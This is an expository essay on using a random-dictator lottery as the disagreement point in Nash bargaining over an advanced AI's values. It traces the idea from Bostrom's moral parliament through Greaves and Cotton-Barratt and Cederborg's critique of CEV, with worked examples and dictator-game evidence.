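# Random dictatorship as the disagreement point for bargaining over AI values

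## Why an imagined bargain over AI values needs a baseline

A random dictatorship picks one member of a group by lottery and enacts whatever that member likes best. In debates over what goals an advanced AI should have, it represents what people would face if they failed to agree. Bargaining theorists call this outcome the disagreement point, or baseline, and measure each person's gain from agreement relative to it. The lottery need never take place. Its expected value to each person is used in the calculation that determines what the AI pursues.

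People want different things from the future, and an AI capable enough to shape most of it would have to act on somebody's wishes. Having it follow its builders' wishes looks like a seizure of power, and a fixed list of today's respectable values would lock in any mistakes in the list. Another option is to work out what people would agree to if they could think the matter through, and have the AI do that.

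The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004), describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters he wants box B. Extrapolation applies the same reasoning to far larger questions, and "coherent" means that the AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, illustrates this with two cases. Nearly everyone would want the AI to stop them from being turned into paperclips, but people differ on pizza toppings, so the AI should stay out of that choice.

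Staying out is not always possible, and then someone has to specify how to combine conflicting wishes. Yudkowsky ruled out a simple majority vote, since a muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a firm one held by 10%. But he gave no formula, and he called his own measures of muddle and uncertainty ad hoc. Arbital gives the example of two people who want juice when you can bring only one kind. You look for a kind that both like or, failing that, one that the first likes and the second doesn't mind, and "flip a coin or something".

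Bargaining theory offers a formula where Yudkowsky gave none. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach. One way it makes "the ideal agreement" precise is with an equation from 1950s economics that measures each person's gain from a "non-cooperative baseline". *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) also models moral evaluation as a hypothetical negotiation among the people affected, but its negotiators exchange reasons for and against an action.

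### The parts of a bargaining problem

The equation comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he considered two people who could cooperate in more than one way and asked what each should expect to get. The method extends to any number of parties.

Nash's bargaining theory begins by assigning numbers to preferences. In his illustration, a Mr. Smith might get a Buick, a Cadillac, or a coin flip between the two. Suppose Smith prefers the Cadillac, and would be equally happy with a certain Buick or an 80% chance of the Cadillac and a 20% chance of no car. If no car has a utility of 0 and the Cadillac has a utility of 1, the Buick's utility to Smith is 0.8. With utilities defined this way, the utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

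The 0 and 1 on Smith's scale were arbitrary choices. Multiplying all his numbers by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged. A 10 on Smith's scale therefore can't be compared with a 10 on his neighbor's. Nash's method never makes that comparison, which is a large part of its appeal when the parties are as far apart as a devout monk and a hedonist.

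Some preferences don't fit on any such scale. Arbital gives the example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. No set of numbers can represent these circular preferences. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) consider bargaining between moral theories rather than people. They point out that theories which judge a gamble only by its worst result don't fit on such a scale either, and they know of no way to adapt the method to them. Extrapolation might make the diner's preferences consistent, but it is less clear why it would change the mind of someone who has thought carefully about risk and still looks only at the worst case.

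Suppose we plot every outcome the parties could bring about on a graph, with one party's utility along each axis. Lotteries between outcomes count as outcomes too, so the set contains the straight line between any two of its points, which makes it convex. Its outer edge, where no party can gain without another losing, is the Pareto frontier. Sensible parties will end up on the frontier. But the frontier includes the outcome where one party gets everything it wants and everybody else gets nothing, so knowing that the parties will reach it leaves nearly all of their dispute unresolved.

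### Nash's answer

The remaining ingredient is the disagreement point: the utility $d_i$ that each party $i$ gets if there is no deal. A party's gain from an outcome $x$ is $u_i(x) - d_i$. Among the feasible outcomes that leave nobody below their disagreement utility, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that makes the product of the gains as large as possible:

$$\max_x \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(u_i(x) - d_i\bigr)$$

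When some parties should count for more than others, each gain gets an exponent $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\max_x \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(u_i(x) - d_i\bigr)^{w_i}$$

Multiplying gains can look arbitrary, but Nash derived the product from conditions on what any reasonable solution should do. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, states them as four axioms:

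1. Pareto optimality: the parties never settle on an outcome when another would be better for all of them.
2. Independence of scale: rewriting a party's utilities in different units doesn't change the agreement.
3. Symmetry: if the graph looks the same after the parties swap places, they gain equally.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear, and the agreed outcome isn't among them, the agreement stands.

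The proof for two parties starts by setting both disagreement utilities to 0 and choosing units so that the feasible outcome with the largest product of utilities is at (1, 1). Then no feasible point has utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, the line segment from it to (1, 1) would also be feasible, and the product would exceed 1 somewhere on it. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where utilities sum to 2. If the whole square were feasible, symmetry and Pareto optimality would make (1, 1) the only possible agreement. By the fourth axiom, (1, 1) is still the agreement when only the actual feasible set is available.

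Critics usually object to the fourth axiom. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recall an old objection that a party's best available outcome sets its level of aspiration, so removing that outcome might fairly change the deal even if nobody was going to pick it. Symmetry can also be dropped, and the other axioms then lead to the weighted formula, as Treutlein (2023) explains in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use degrees of belief in each moral theory as the weights. In a bargain among people, the natural choice is one equal share per person. Since $g^{a}g^{b} = g^{a+b}$, a thousand people with identical values and gains can enter the formula as one party with a thousand shares.

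Without a baseline, a rule for combining values can leave a party worse off than if it had not compromised. One simple rule of this kind rescales everyone's utilities to the same spread and then maximizes the sum. Treutlein illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose between two actions. If each does what is best for itself, both get a utility of 0. The two utility functions already have the same spread, so the rule just adds them up, and it selects an outcome worth 3 to the second player but −1 to the first, who would have done better without a compromise. Treutlein takes this to disqualify the rule, because a rational player would refuse to take part. A utilitarian could reply that people are sometimes morally required to accept a loss, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a theory that maximizes expected moral value over the bargaining approach. But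 if the aim is an agreement, every party needs a reason to sign, which requires a baseline for judging whether it gains.

### Moving only the baseline

How much depends on that answer is easiest to see in a small case. Ana and Ben must settle how an AI will use 100 units of resources. Each cares only about the units used in his or her own way, and values the hundredth as much as the first, so utility is simply the number of units. If Ana gets $x$, the Nash product is $(x - d_A)(100 - x - d_B)$, which is largest at

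$$x = \frac{100 + d_A - d_B}{2}$$

or at the nearest possible split if that number falls outside the range from 0 to 100. The table keeps the resources, the wants and the rule fixed and changes only what happens if talks fail.

| If there is no deal | Baseline (Ana, Ben) | Agreement (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gets anything | (0, 0) | (50, 50) |
| Ana keeps 40 units, Ben gets none | (40, 0) | (70, 30) |
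| Each keeps 20 units | (20, 20) | (50, 50) |
| Ana gets nothing; Ben suffers something as bad for him as 100 units are good | (0, −100) | (100, 0) |

In the second row, Ana first gets back the 40 units she would have had anyway, and the two then split the other 60. In the third row, raising both baselines equally changes nothing. In the last row, Ben hands over everything, but the formula counts this as a good outcome for him because he is 100 better off than he would have been without a deal.

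According to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a baseline affects a bargain in two ways. It rules out any outcome that leaves some party worse off than disagreement would, and it gives more bargaining power to whoever has little to gain from a deal, as Ana does in the second row. In a bargain over the values of a powerful AI, the difference between the rows could determine what happens to most of the future.

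### When nobody is really bargaining

In an ordinary negotiation, the baseline is a fact that people can check. In Nash's example, two traders, Bill and Jack, have goods but no money. If they fail to agree, Bill keeps his book, whip, ball, bat and box, and Jack keeps his pen, toy, knife and hat. From that baseline, the best deal is for Bill to trade everything except his box for all of Jack's goods except the hat. Bill gains 12 on his utility scale, and Jack gains 5 on his.

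Nash simplified the problem by considering only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so both stay as they were if they don't reach a deal. Many real bargains don't meet that condition. In *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, Vartiainen (2007) imagines two roommates negotiating over cleaning and music in the only available apartment in town. If the talks collapse, they still have to live together, and the problem as described leaves open how they would behave.

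Unlike the roommates, the parties to an imagined bargain over AI values never find out what disagreement is like. The parties to CEV are idealized versions of people, better informed and more reflective than anyone alive. They never meet, so there are no actual talks that could break down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that bargaining between moral theories is likewise only a metaphor, and that no obvious fact settles what would happen without agreement. Treutlein encounters the same problem with agents in distant parts of the universe who adjust to one another without any contact.

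A factual baseline, set by what would happen if humanity failed to agree about AI, could favor the strongest party. Perhaps whichever company or government developed the technology first would choose the values. It would then enter the bargain with a high baseline and, like Ana with her 40 units, get most of the prize. Levine and colleagues value the contractualist approach partly because it keeps one side from simply imposing its view on the others, and a baseline that copies the existing balance of power would remove much of that protection. Treutlein considers another baseline that sounds factual, in which the parties choose what they would do without a deal to improve their bargaining position. He finds that the resulting agreement can be worse than what the players would get if each just pursued its own goals.

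Vartiainen derives the reference point from the axioms themselves. For two parties, he adapts Nash's four conditions and proves that they single out a pair of feasible outcomes, an agreement and a reference point, chosen together to maximize the product of the differences between them. If Ana and Ben can only divide or waste the 100 units, the reference point is nothing for either, and they split the units evenly. If the outcome in the last row of the table is also feasible, it becomes the reference point, and Ana gets everything. This may not matter much for most household disputes, but the feasible set for a very powerful AI contains nearly every terrible thing it could do to somebody.

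No fact determines the baseline, or disagreement point, so it has to be chosen on other grounds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the choice as part of designing the theory, and would choose the point that makes the resulting verdicts acceptable. They offer three natural candidates.

- The worst case, which they call the anti-utopia point. Each party's baseline is the lowest utility it could get from any available option, or from any option on the Pareto frontier. Often no single outcome is that bad for everyone at once.
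- The random dictator. Each party's favorite outcome comes about with a probability equal to that party's weight, and the baseline is what this lottery is worth to each of them. Yudkowsky, in a 2023 note on Arbital, connects this baseline with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for a parliament of moral theories.
- An outside status quo, which depends on something other than the parties' utilities, such as the result of doing nothing.

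They don't choose among the three, and they see no uniquely compelling way to do so.

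## Where the random-dictator baseline comes from

The random-dictator baseline began as a way for one person to handle moral uncertainty. Bostrom (2009) asked in *Moral uncertainty* how to act when you don't know which moral theory is correct. Suppose you can't decide between total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's happiness, and average utilitarianism, which uses happiness per person. Creating a new person who is happy, but less happy than those already alive, might raise the total by 5 and lower the average by 2. It is hard to say how confident in total utilitarianism you would have to be to create that person, because the 5 and the 2 are in different units.

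### Bostrom's parliament

Bostrom was working on the problem with the philosopher Toby Ord, and the best they had was a metaphor that Bostrom thought was roughly right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how probable you think the theory is. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and you do whatever the parliament decides. Delegates for an unlikely theory can still win on the few issues that matter most to them if they give up influence on other issues.

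Under majority rule, delegates with 51 of 100 seats have no reason to concede anything. Bostrom addresses this with what he calls "an extra trick". The delegates "act as if the Parliament's decision were a stochastic variable", with each action's probability of winning equal to its share of the votes. He says this eliminates the "artificial 50% threshold" that gives a majority bloc absolute power. But without the delegates' knowledge, the parliament always takes the action with the most votes, which avoids the drawbacks of actually randomizing.

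Bostrom's example is a person who gives 10% probability to total utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. The egoist delegates would win any majority vote. But if they believe that chance will decide, they see ten utilitarian votes out of a hundred as a 10% risk of a life devoted entirely to the general good, so they have a reason to offer concessions in exchange for those votes. Bostrom imagines the person giving part of their income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future, and otherwise living selfishly.

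The post mentions neither dictators nor disagreement points, and Bostrom left much of the design open. In a comment reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on LessWrong, he calls the "fake randomization step" one of several features he simply postulates. He also wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but had not fully specified what that meant, and he had no rule for setting the agenda.

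### Proportional chances voting

Twelve years later, Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, filled in some of the details. They date Bostrom's idea to 2006 and tentatively recommend a voting method called proportional chances voting. It has four steps:

1. Each delegate receives one vote on each motion.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, add new options, or agree to support a compromise.
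3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. Each option gets a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

In the main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry, but she has doubts about eating animals. Her parliament has 100 delegates.

| Moral view | Delegates | Permissible dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
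| Vertebrates count too, but clams don't | 30 | Linguine |
| All animals count | 10 | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

Newberry and Ord give two reasons for preferring their method to voting rules under which the most popular option wins. First, under those rules a group with more than half the votes decides everything, whereas under their method each vote adds to an option's chance of winning, so a minority always has something to bargain with. Second, large groups gain from seeking compromises, because every vote for an option they dread makes it more likely to win. A group also can't gain power by claiming that every issue is extremely important, because its number of delegates depends only on Kira's confidence in its view.

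If someone actually held the lottery, an option that almost everyone rejects would sometimes win. Newberry and Ord therefore keep Bostrom's pretense. The delegates negotiate and vote as if step 4 will take place, but the option with the most votes wins. Real legislators would eventually notice this, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their imaginary delegates don't know.

They think Kira's parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, though they admit that the example lacks the detail for a formal answer. The ten delegates for all animals would bargain to draw votes away from the linguine, and every delegate outside the human-welfare group would bargain to draw votes away from the pie. Nobody strongly objects to the curry.

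The pretense causes a problem if the bargaining fails. Suppose the 20 delegates who object only to pork vote for curry, so that the count is 40 for pie, 30 for linguine and 30 for curry. The delegates think the pie has a 40% chance of winning, but it is certain to win, although 60 of them consider it impermissible. In an open vote, those 60 could unite behind one dish and defeat the pie. Delegates who believe in the lottery have no such reason to unite, because moving votes between linguine and curry would leave the pie's chance at 40%.

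In a footnote, Newberry and Ord compare their method with random dictatorship, which the voting literature calls Random Dictator. The two are mathematically similar because you could carry out step 4 by mixing all the ballots and drawing one. They reject the name because "dictator" suggests that one voter gets everything, while the ballot drawn may support a negotiated compromise. Without negotiation, every delegate would vote for their favorite option and the two procedures would be the same, so a random dictatorship is what the delegates expect if nobody makes a deal.

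### From a voting rule to a baseline

In the LessWrong discussion, online by October 2014, participants had already turned this expectation into a disagreement point. While they were trying to make the parliament precise, one proposed replacing the vote with Nash bargaining but saw no natural disagreement point. Another suggested the outcome with no trade, a random draw among the theories' top options, weighted by credence (the probability a person gives each theory). The first commenter liked this but also offered as alternatives each theory's worst utility and the life of a typical person, who is kind to family, gives something to charity, tells white lies and cheats a little on taxes. These proposals closely match the three candidates that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later listed.

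The commenter who proposed the lottery replied that no other baseline could be justified, because the parliament's rules already determine what happens without a trade. But under Bostrom's rules, the option with the most votes wins if there is no trade, and the lottery is only what the delegates believe will happen. There is still a case for using the lottery, because the delegates' beliefs determine which deals they will accept.

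The philosopher Hilary Greaves built the lottery into a worked-out bargaining model in an undated set of slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*. Greaves treats the parliament as a Nash bargain in which each theory's exponent is its credence and the lottery is the disagreement point.

Credence now enters the calculation twice, in the lottery and in the exponents. One LessWrong commenter at first thought the lottery alone was enough, but changed their mind because a theory with nine delegates counts nine times in the Nash product.

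Counting credence twice, in both the baseline and the exponents, can change the result a good deal. Another commenter considered two theories with credences of 90% and 10%, whose possible utilities fill a quarter of a circle with radius 1. The lottery gives the first theory an expected utility of 0.9 and the second 0.1. With equal exponents, the Nash solution from that baseline is about 0.96 and 0.29. With exponents of 9 and 1, it is about 0.99 and 0.16, so the less likely theory gets little more than half as much. The commenter mistakenly reported roughly this second pair as the result of a baseline of zero, which gives about 0.95 and 0.32 with the same exponents.

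Greaves and Cotton-Barratt made the definition formal and gave the point its name. If the agent has credence $p_i$ in theory $i$, and $a_i$ is that theory's highest-ranked option, the random dictator point gives theory $j$ a utility of

$$d_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \, u_j(a_i)$$

Unlike Greaves's slides, the paper keeps its argument independent of the choice of baseline as far as possible, and notes where the choice changes a result. It circulated as a preprint in 2019 and appeared in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, discuss a 2023 version and observe that it still leaves the disagreement point open. They say the theory selects a range of answers rather than one until someone fixes that point.

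The formula also assumes that each theory ranks a single option highest. Kira's case breaks this assumption, because the view that forbids only pork permits both linguine and curry. If it ranks them equally, the chance of linguine could be anything from 30% to 50%, which matters because the other views do not rank the two dishes equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge the problem of ties and set it aside.

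One of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's tests favors the random dictator point over the simplest worst-case baseline. They imagine a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether animals have moral status. He is weighing three sensible proposals when he receives a fourth, to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals. No theory he takes seriously favors it, so it shouldn't affect his choice among the others. But on the theory that counts animals, it lowers the worst available utility from 10 to −50, and so lowers a baseline set at that utility. The random dictator point doesn't change, because no theory ranks the rat experiment first. A worst-case baseline can also pass the test if it is set using only options on the Pareto frontier.

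A more recent bargaining approach starts from shares of resources instead of chances of ruling. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin with the intuition that if you have x% credence in a theory, you should spend x% of your resources as it recommends. This can waste money. Suppose Jane splits her credence evenly between two theories, so she gives half her savings to a fertility program and half to a contraception program. The effects cancel out. Under both theories, buying malaria nets would be better than achieving nothing, so Kaczmarek and colleagues let imaginary representatives of the theories coordinate.

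### From moral theories to people

In all of these proposals, the parties are theories that one person is weighing. Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital article on CEV applied the parliament to disagreements between people. He cites Bostrom's model in a single sentence to support his view that CEV need not follow the majority, since the model lets a party use much of its limited influence on the decision it cares about most.

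His example is an animal-rights activist, who shouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Once a superintelligence could provide for people, few of them would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. The original text doesn't mention voting by chance, which a reader would have found only by following the link to Bostrom's post.

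The stakes are higher in a parliament of humanity than in Kira's parliament of theories, because people whose values lose have to live in the world that results, whereas a theory can't be harmed by losing.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) traces the idea from Bostrom's post to Arbital and then to Newberry and Ord. It concludes that delegates for billions of people would have to negotiate and vote on the assumption that chance settles the result. Otherwise, Cederborg writes, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. He is concerned about how this assumption helps delegates whose principals want to hurt other people.

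Cederborg considers a parliament that votes only once, on which successor AI to build. He uses a single vote because Newberry and Ord had shown that separate votes can produce circular decisions. For example, if three equally likely theories rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

Voting on a successor AI carries another danger, which people at two workshops in Boston had described in the LessWrong discussion. If an AI governed by several value systems considered a successor that represented only some of them, those included would vote for it and those left out would vote against it, so a majority could permanently lock out the rest. None of the voting methods the workshops tried reliably prevented this. One commenter suggested that belief in the lottery could help, because representatives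 who didn't yet know what proposals were coming would have reason to agree not to support any lockout. But the commenter also warned that some might refuse to sign if they expected a chance to lock out their opponents first.

Cederborg's post doesn't use the phrase "random dictator" either. Yudkowsky introduced the term "random-dictator baseline" into the CEV debate in the 2023 Arbital note, where he credits Cederborg and accepts his objection about hostile parties.

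### Three uses of one lottery

The literature uses this lottery in three ways, and they can give different results for the same dinner.

| Use of the lottery | What happens | Kira's dinner | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold it | A draw selects one party, and that party's favorite wins | 40% pie, 30–50% linguine, 10–30% curry | Random Dictator is an existing voting procedure; Bostrom and Newberry and Ord decline to hold a lottery |
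| Vote as if it will take place | Delegates bargain and vote believing in the lottery, but the option with the most votes wins | Probably curry | Bostrom; Newberry and Ord |
| Measure gains from it | Its expected utility is the disagreement point in a Nash bargain | Any result that leaves no view worse off than the lottery would | A commenter on LessWrong; Greaves; Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, as one candidate |

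Guaranteed curry fails the test in the last row. Kira would enjoy it least, so the human-welfare delegates rank it last and prefer the baseline's 40% chance of pie. A Nash bargain over this dinner alone can't leave them worse off than that. Newberry and Ord's delegates can still settle on curry because they may trade votes across motions, and a group with little at stake in one meal might give up its votes for a small concession elsewhere.

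Refusing a deal also has different consequences. In Nash's formula, if the parties disagree, they all fall back on the lottery of favorites. In a parliament, delegates who walk out take only their own votes with them, and the rest can go on bargaining. If the human-welfare group walked out and the other 60 agreed on curry, the group would face a 40% chance of pie and a 60% chance of curry. The group would do better under the lottery of favorites, which also gives linguine a chance.

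Greaves finds that when there are only two options and nothing in between, Nash bargaining from the random-dictator baseline recommends actually holding the lottery.

The difference between voting and bargaining carries over to CEV. Cederborg describes delegates who vote, while Yudkowsky's note describes a baseline for negotiation. The two proposals are the same only if all the other parties stop cooperating too when one refuses to agree.

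## Working out what the lottery is worth to each party

To use the lottery as a baseline for negotiation, you have to calculate its value to each party. The formula for the random dictator point applies to people as well as moral theories. For each possible winner, including the party itself, you multiply the chance of winning by how much the party values that winner's favorite outcome, then add up the results.

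The calculation requires a list of entrants, each entrant's chance of winning, what each would do after winning, and how everyone else would value the result. The designer of the procedure chooses the entrants and their chances, and entering each person gives a different lottery from entering each value system. Whoever does the calculation has to predict what the winners would do and how much the losers would value it.

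### A lottery among three groups

Suppose groups A, B and C have 50%, 30% and 20% chances of winning the lottery. Each gives a utility of 1 to the outcome it would choose.

| Winner | Chance | Utility to A | Utility to B | Utility to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 30% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Baseline** | | **0.59** | **0.62** | **0.45** |

Each baseline is the weighted average of the column above it. For C, it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.45.

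B's baseline is higher than A's, but this doesn't mean that B is better off, because each group has its own scale. The baselines only show which outcomes a group would refuse. A would reject any deal worth less than 0.59 to it, so it would refuse to let either B or C have its way completely. B and C would both refuse to let A rule.

C's baseline is 0.45, of which 0.2 comes from its own victory and 0.25 from how A and B would treat it if they won. A's own victory contributes 0.5 of its 0.59 baseline. A small group's baseline therefore depends mostly on how other groups would behave. If A's rule were worth 0.6 to C instead of 0.2, C's baseline would rise to 0.65. If ten percentage points of A's chance of winning went to C instead, raising C's chance from 20% to 30%, C's baseline would rise only to 0.53.

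In a lottery among eight billion people, almost all of a typical person's baseline comes from the chance that someone else wins. Suppose half of all possible winners would let you live as you please, which is worth 0.9 to you. Your baseline is then at least 0.45, and it would be practically the same if you had no chance of winning. The exception is someone who values resources in proportion to their amount and wants to use them for a goal that no other winner would support. That person's baseline is only their own chance of winning, one in eight billion. If 1% of people shared the goal, the baseline would be at least 0.01, nearly all of it from other people's chances.

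The table has nine utilities, three of which equal 1 by definition, so filling it in takes six predictions. With $n$ parties it takes $n(n-1)$, or about 64 quintillion for eight billion people. Anyone attempting this would have to sort people into types. Merging parties with identical preferences is harmless, since replacing A with fifty copies, each with a 1% chance, would leave every baseline in the table unchanged. But two equally selfish people don't have identical preferences, because each would look after himself.

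### Winners with more than one favorite

As Kira's dinner showed, the formula gives no definite baseline when a winner has several favorites, unless everyone else is indifferent among them too, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note. Many people would have several favorites. Someone who cares only about their own life is indifferent among all outcomes that give them the same life, however much those outcomes differ for everyone else.

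Suppose a modest party needs only 1% of all resources to get everything it wants, while a resource-hungry party values every unit equally and would take everything. Each has a 50% chance of winning the lottery. If the modest party wins, it doesn't care whether the other 99% goes to the hungry party or to waste. The hungry party's baseline is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.995 if it would get the leftover resources, but only 0.5 if they would be wasted.

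The tie can change the agreement as well as the baseline. Suppose the modest party values each part of its 1% equally, and the two parties bargain by Nash's rule with equal weights. If the modest party would have wasted the other 99% as dictator, it gets its full 1% in the bargain. If it would have left the other 99% to the hungry party, the hungry party won't accept less than 99.5%. The modest party then gets only half of what it wants, even though leaving the rest to the hungry party would not have reduced its own share as dictator.

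One way to settle ties is to impose a rule on winners. Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, considers two players who have no fixed fallback. If they don't agree, an even chance decides which of them picks the outcome, and the winner must help the loser whenever that costs the winner nothing. If the first player would pick $(x_{\max}, y)$ and the second $(x, y_{\max})$, the baseline is the midpoint:

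$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(x_{\max} + x),\ \tfrac{1}{2}(y + y_{\max})\right)$$

For the modest and hungry parties, this gives 0.5 and 0.995.

Soileau then uses the lottery again instead of Nash's product. Neither player would accept less than the midpoint, so Soileau removes every outcome that gives either player less. The same lottery over the remaining outcomes has a higher midpoint, and the process repeats until one outcome is left. If the possible utilities fill a quarter of a circle with radius 1, the lottery is worth 0.5 to each player in the first round and about 0.68 in the second, and its value approaches about 0.71 over further rounds.

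With three or more parties, a duty to help the losers isn't enough to settle the outcome, because the winner may have to choose which of them to help. Voting theorists usually handle this with random serial dictatorship, which puts the parties in a random order. The first narrows the options to its favorites, the second narrows those to its own favorites, and so on.

In Kira's dinner, this removes the ambiguity left by the 20 delegates who object only to pork. When one of them comes first, the next delegate with a preference between linguine and curry chooses. Of the other 80 delegates, 70 prefer linguine and 10 prefer curry, so linguine gets seven-eighths of the 20%. The lottery becomes 40% pie, 47.5% linguine and 12.5% curry.

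These probabilities are hard to calculate exactly for a large group. Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013), in *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship*, prove that the problem is #P-complete, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no efficient method exists. It is just as hard even if every voter only sorts the options into liked and disliked. This probably isn't a serious obstacle to using the lottery as a baseline, though, because a computer could easily follow the procedure for 10,000 random orders and average the results. The standard error of that estimate is at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

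Voting theorists have another worry about ties. When no voter has ties, random dictatorship is the only method that treats voters alike, gives none of them a reason to lie, and never picks an outcome when another would be at least as good for everyone and better for someone. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, a 2015 paper, shows that no extension to voters with ties is both efficient and proof against lying, even under a much weaker standard of honesty. Random serial dictatorship avoids this result only because it meets a looser standard of efficiency. Each outcome it picks is efficient, but all the voters might still prefer a different lottery. This defect is tolerable in a baseline because the bargain is meant to improve on the lottery.

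Tie-breaking rules don't cover near-ties, because they apply only when the winner is exactly indifferent. A modest winner who even slightly prefers to leave the stars untouched isn't indifferent, so under Soileau's rule that winner may leave the 99% unused, which would lower the hungry party's baseline from 0.995 to 0.5.

### What people with total power would do

To fill in the rest of the table, you would have to predict how each person would run the world if nobody could stop them. Under CEV, the ruler is also an extrapolated version of the person. An example on Arbital describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to civilizations. The Capulets' baseline depends on whether that conversation would work. A random-dictator baseline also requires a complete plan for the world from every possible winner,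 even on questions that CEV would leave alone.

The lottery's value also depends on what the winner is allowed to do. In an example from *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (2019), two people face two alternatives. One is worth 24 to the first person and nothing to the second, and the other is worth nothing to the first and 4 to the second. The lottery is therefore worth 12 to the first and 2 to the second. If they can transfer utility like money when they bargain, Nash bargaining splits the gain of 10 equally, leaving them with 17 and 7. The second person gets more than the 4 they would get by winning the lottery, because a lottery winner can only choose an alternative, not take utility from the other person. If the winner could also claim the whole 24, the lottery would be worth 12 to each of them, and the deal would give them the same. A ruler backed by a superintelligence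 could presumably claim everything.

The closest experimental evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much of it to give to another person, who can't refuse. Engel pooled more than a hundred of these experiments in *Dictator games* (2011). On average, dictators gave away 28.3% of the money, and 36% of the time they gave nothing, according to the summary of his results in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019).

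Suppose, unrealistically, that lottery winners behaved like these dictators and that each loser were in the recipient's position. Leaving aside its own chance of winning, a party that values resources in proportion to their amount would have a baseline of about 0.28. A party that would be satisfied by any gift at all would have a baseline of 0.64. So you need to know how many winners would give nothing, as well as how much they would give on average. Some of Engel's statistical models are the right kind for this purpose because they separate the decision to give from the decision about how much.

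Larney and colleagues compare these results with the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. Offers in that game average 40–50% in industrialized societies. Some of what looks like fairness in ordinary dealings is probably fear of refusal, which a lottery winner would have no reason to feel.

The obvious objection is that people might be less generous with a planet than with $20. Larney and colleagues tested this as far as the data allow, by combining 31 comparisons between low and high stakes with 3,233 participants in total. In the ultimatum game, higher stakes made almost no difference. In the dictator game, they reduced giving by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. But the effect seemed to grow with the gap between the stakes. Their fitted line for the dictator game is

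$$d = -0.048 + 0.243 \log_{10}(\text{ratio of high to low stakes})$$

where $d$ is the drop in giving, measured in standard deviations. At a ratio of 100, the largest in their dictator-game data, it predicts a drop of 0.44. Going from $20 to $20 trillion is a ratio of a trillion, for which the line predicts a drop of almost 2.9 standard deviations, probably enough to wipe out giving altogether.

That last number is not credible, because the median high stake in these dictator games was $20, and the largest was about 100 days' wages. The upward trend is also uncertain, since it is statistically significant only if you assume in advance that it can't be downward. In one experiment in Bangladesh that raised the stakes a hundredfold, the effect depended on how the choice was described. Higher stakes cut giving by 1.1 standard deviations when dictators were asked to give, but had no clear effect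 when the choice was described as taking, where giving if anything rose slightly. Each version had 45 participants.

Rulers can also take what other people already have, which a standard dictator game doesn't allow. Engel found that adding this option had no significant effect on giving. According to *Dictator games*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts, Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's results in 2014 and found them robust except on this point, where their analysis showed a significant fall in giving. For the lottery, the version of the game that allows taking is more worrying, even before counting winners who would want to harm others.

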